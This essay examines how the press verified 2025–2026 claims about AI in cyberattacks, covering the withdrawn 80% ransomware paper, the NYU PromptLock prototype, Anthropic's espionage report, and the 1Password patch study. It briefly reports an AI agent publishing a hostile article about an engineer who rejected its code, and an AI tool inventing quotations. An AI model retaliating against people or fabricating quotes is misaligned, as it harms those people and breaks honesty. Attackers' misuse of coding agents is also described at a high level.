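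Anthropic and OpenAI could each now publish a hash of their December findings combined with a secret random number to prevent guessing. This would not reveal the algorithms, and once the details are released, it would let outsiders check whether the two companies had found the same thing. They could also set a date for releasing the details. An embargo on a software flaw normally has a deadline, but the joint statement does not give one.

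## How well does the press check claims about AI and cyberattacks?

Reporters often cover doubts about a claim once someone else has raised them, but they seldom find the problem first. In three prominent cases from 2025, outside security researchers or the people who had written the code exposed the weakness in the claim. Most of the early stories examined here were still uncorrected months later.

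The press matters most for claims that criminals or spies used AI in an attack, because no maintainer can accept or reject them. But reporters rarely see the AI company's logs or the victim's network.

### What reporters can do

News outlets can cover a claim most quickly by reprinting it unchanged, as Zawya did with *ESET discovers PromptLock, the first AI-powered ransomware* (2025), a press release from the antivirus company ESET. Rewriting an announcement takes longer but doesn't necessarily involve more checking. A day after Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign run largely by AI, *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) relayed the company's account.

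Reporters can also ask the people involved. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* draws on answers from ESET and the New York University (NYU) researchers who wrote the program. This works well when somebody knows the answer and has no reason to hide it.

Outside experts help when the people involved do have such a reason. CyberScoop quoted Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, on what was missing from Anthropic's spying report. The experts usually read the same document as the reporter, though, so they can point out missing evidence but can't supply it.

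Internal documents can help reporters check claims about AI and cyberattacks, as they did for the press report on Microsoft's review of early Mythos findings. They show what a company thought before it decided what to tell the public, though whoever leaks them chooses which ones to release.

Finally, a reporter can test a product. A test would have suited SquareX's dispute with Perplexity, which was partly about whether a permission prompt appeared on the screen. But nobody can rerun a past attack, so reporters covering attacks have to rely on the other methods.

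### Eight groups and 2,272 attacks

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's business school and two employees of the security company Safe Security wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Their paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), counted 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them (80.83%) to groups that use AI.

The figure of 2,272 is the sum of all recorded attacks by eight groups, including 815 by LockBit. It would include every attack by a group even if that group had used AI only once, for example to polish an email.

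The evidence that these groups used AI at all was thin too. Akira accounted for 314 attacks, but the source listed for it is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. The source for FunkSec does describe a group powered by AI, but FunkSec accounted for only 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered. Almost any security specialist would have told a reporter that something was wrong with that claim.

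The exaggeration began in the paper's summary, not in the press. Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI" in the body of the paper, but in the summary they wrote that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) then reported that 80% were "powered by AI".

Most of the coverage followed an article on MIT Sloan's website. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* repeated the number, as did Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, for the technology site Dataconomy. Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says* credited the study to MIT alone, though a security company had co-written it. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told SecureWorld readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". He also printed the totals for four of the groups, which show how the paper arrived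 at its figure. None of the four stories quoted anyone outside the project.

Beaumont checked the paper's claims, which the reporters hadn't done. He called it "almost complete nonsense" and noted that it described the malicious program Emotet as driven by AI, though he said Emotet had not existed for years. MIT Sloan took the paper down in November, about seven months after its date and two months after the September stories. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Siegel's defence that the paper's main points were that attackers' use of AI is growing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. Those claims are more modest than the 80% figure in the paper's subtitle.

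Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration. Techzine and TechRadar both cited Google's AI search summary as evidence against the figure. This is a poor check because the summary draws on what others have published and may repeat the critics.

Beaumont went too far in the other direction when he wrote that ransomware using generative AI "is not a thing", in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. Anthropic had reported in August that a criminal used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware. Beaumont's experience of real incidents is good evidence that AI was behind far fewer than 80% of attacks, but not that it was behind none.

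### The prototype on VirusTotal

On 26 August 2025, ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. It found the samples on VirusTotal, where people upload files to see whether antivirus programs recognise them.

PromptLock contained written instructions for a language model instead of the finished code found in ordinary ransomware. On each run, the model wrote new code to list the victim's files, pick out the valuable ones, and steal or encrypt them. Antivirus programs that look for known code have trouble recognising code that changes every time.

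A team at NYU created the PromptLock ransomware prototype. They uploaded it during testing without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. One complete run cost about 70 cents at commercial prices. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the team's paper, states that the prototype can't spread from one machine to another and lacks advanced ways of avoiding detection.

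ESET's announcement was more careful than much of the coverage. ESET (2025) wrote that nobody had seen PromptLock in actual attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. But the headline included the phrase "first AI-powered ransomware", and some reporters implied that criminals were already using the program. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* joked that AI had at least convinced "some ransomware operators" to use it. In *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, published by Expert Insights, Witts (2025) wrote in the first sentence that ESET had found the program "in the wild", but later wrote that it had not yet appeared there.

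Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) repeated ESET's caveat and reported that the Bitcoin address in the ransom instructions traced back to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. A criminal who wanted to be paid would probably not have used that address.

Neither ESET nor a journalist discovered who wrote the ransomware. The NYU team that wrote it contacted ESET, which updated its announcement on 3 September, eight days after publishing it. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of the ransomware's origin two days after the announcement. If so, ESET already knew when the press release dated 29 August went out on Zawya, though the office that sent it may not have been told.

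ESET and the NYU researchers both gained from the publicity. ESET sells protection against ransomware, and it still describes the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Md Raz, the lead author at NYU, told CyberScoop that the coverage spread so widely because people had presented the program as "in the wild".

Some of the corrections were also flawed. iTnews wrote that ESET had judged the files were the work of malicious actors, which overstates what ESET had published. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* (2025) replaced the discredited example with an extortion campaign that Anthropic had reported in August. That campaign may well have happened, but SecurityWeek quotes no victim or investigator confirming it. The passages it quotes from Anthropic also describe stolen data and ransom demands rather than locked files.

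### Which stories were corrected

| Outlet | Claim | Correction to the original story |
|---|---|---|
| Infosecurity Magazine | PromptLock | Update on 5 September 2025 |
| The Hacker News | PromptLock | Update with ESET's clarification |
| Tom's Hardware | PromptLock | None by May 2026 |
| Expert Insights (Witts) | PromptLock | None by September 2026 |
| TechRadar | 80% of ransomware | None by March 2026 |
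| Dataconomy (Çelebi) | 80% of ransomware | None by June 2026 |
| SecureWorld (Sivesind) | 80% of ransomware | None by July 2026 |
| Mugglehead | 80% of ransomware | None by July 2026 |

Two of these eight stories acknowledge the problem. The eight aren't a random sample, so 25% isn't an estimate of how often the trade press corrects itself. Infosecurity Magazine put its update at the end and left the opening unchanged, so the story still begins by describing ransomware "currently in development".

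Pixel Envy noticed that the same TechRadar writer, Efosa Udinmwen, wrote both the original story and the one about the withdrawal. The second story says that "several outlets" had cited the paper but doesn't mention that TechRadar was one of them, and the first doesn't link to the second.

The two claims may have fared differently because of what their originators did. The NYU team contacted ESET and at least one outlet, and ESET put a dated explanation at the top of its announcement. MIT Sloan rewrote its article, which is now Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and added a note that it had removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". A reporter who returned to that article would find no sign that the 80% figure was in doubt.

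Uncorrected stories can also mislead later writers. In October 2025, a month after the clarification, *When AI Turns Against Us*, published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, still presented the discovery of PromptLock as an example of attackers turning AI into a weapon.

#### Ars Technica's invented quotations

Outlets can act much faster when the error is their own. On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had written a hostile article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected its code. According to Futurism, Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words Ars Technica attributed to him. Two days later the site replaced the story with an apology. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) explains that an AI tool had made up the quotations, contrary to the site's policy, and that a review of recent work had found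 no other cases.

TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site dismissed the reporter, Benj Edwards. According to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, a summary of Futurism's story, Edwards said he was working in bed with a fever and made the mistake while trying to extract exact quotations with an experimental AI tool. Comparing each quotation with its source would have caught the error in minutes.

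Shambaugh knew what he had said, and only Ars Technica could be at fault. But an outlet that repeats a false statistic can blame the university that published it, and no particular reader has reason to complain.

### Anthropic's spying report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's full account. The most quoted figure was that AI had performed 80–90% of the campaign.

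Within days, security specialists objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, that let others recognise the same attacker. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value". Beaumont told CyberScoop that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne explains that without indicators, other organisations can't tell whether the campaign hit them too. He contrasts the report with a recent warning about Chinese spying from CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

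The critics were right to ask for this evidence, but its absence doesn't show the report is false. A company may withhold indicators, for instance to avoid revealing how it detects misuse. It could still give them to an agency such as CISA, which could say publicly whether they match attacks it knows about.

Even a full set of indicators would not test Anthropic's 80–90% figure, because indicators can show that somebody broke into a network but not whether a person or a model chose each step. An outsider would also need the account logs and a definition of what Anthropic was counting. The definition matters because an agent can issue thousands of commands while a human makes a handful of decisions, so AI could account for 90% of the commands in an attack that a human closely directed.

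The press did better here than with the ransomware paper, because several outlets reported the objections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* put the claim and the scepticism in the same headline. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* focused mainly on the doubts but accepted that AI carried out "roughly 80-90%" of the attack, the part outsiders could check least.

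A target that found the intrusion in its own records could confirm Anthropic's claim, as could a security firm that had followed the same group. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malicious software, lists later Anthropic threat reports beside the original, including one from September 2026 tagged with 37 groups. These reports make the claim more plausible if they are accurate, but they can't replace outside confirmation because they also rely on Anthropic's view of its own logs.

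### Headlines about the 1Password study

1Password's study of AI-written patches covered six vulnerabilities chosen for their difficulty. Neither CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* nor Underhill's (2026) *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* mentions this in the headline, though both later describe the vulnerabilities as complex. The Japanese outlet ITmedia also reported in its headline, without qualification, that three patches in four were defective.

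The outlets deserve only part of the blame, because the paper's own title was about as broad until 1Password narrowed it in October.

CyberScoop made a more serious mistake in the text. It said 47% of patches fixed the vulnerability without causing new problems, while Underhill gave the correct figure of 26.0%. The higher figure is close to the 46.1% that 1Password reports when it also counts patches that changed the program's behaviour in other ways. In its next paragraph, CyberScoop quotes the researchers' definition of success, which rules out such changes. It also calls Keith Hoodlet, one of the three authors, John.

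CyberScoop noted that neither the study nor a comparable one had tested the newest models. It also interviewed someone outside 1Password, a vice president at Veracode, but Veracode sells tools for checking code and has its own reasons to stress that AI-written code needs checking. Underhill's article appeared on eSecurity Planet, which discloses that it may earn money from links to the companies it covers. Trail of Bits published its criticism of the study a month later, so neither reporter could have included it.

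### Did the press parrot Anthropic's claims about Mythos?

Schneier complained in June 2026 that "so many press outlets" had "uncritically parroted" Anthropic that people now assumed Mythos was the best model at finding vulnerabilities. He named no outlets. A reader objected that he couldn't call the belief false without the data Anthropic was withholding.

Some of the coverage did more than repeat Anthropic's claims. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*, published before curl's June release, includes both praise from Cloudflare's security chief and Stenberg's dismissal of the excitement as marketing. Help Net Security made the large number of unchecked findings its headline. The press report on Microsoft's internal documents was favourable to Mythos, but it had evidence that didn't come from Anthropic.

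CyberScoop's article doesn't mention that Cloudflare was one of the partners Anthropic had given early access. It also says that Stenberg had gained access to Mythos, when someone else ran the scan for him.

Schneier was probably thinking of the first stories, in April. Reporters then had little to check Anthropic's account against, though AISLE published its replication within two days. Someone could test his charge properly by drawing a random sample of stories from the two weeks after the 7 April announcement. They could count how many quoted a person with no tie to Anthropic, and how many reported that Anthropic had kept the details of nearly all its findings secret.
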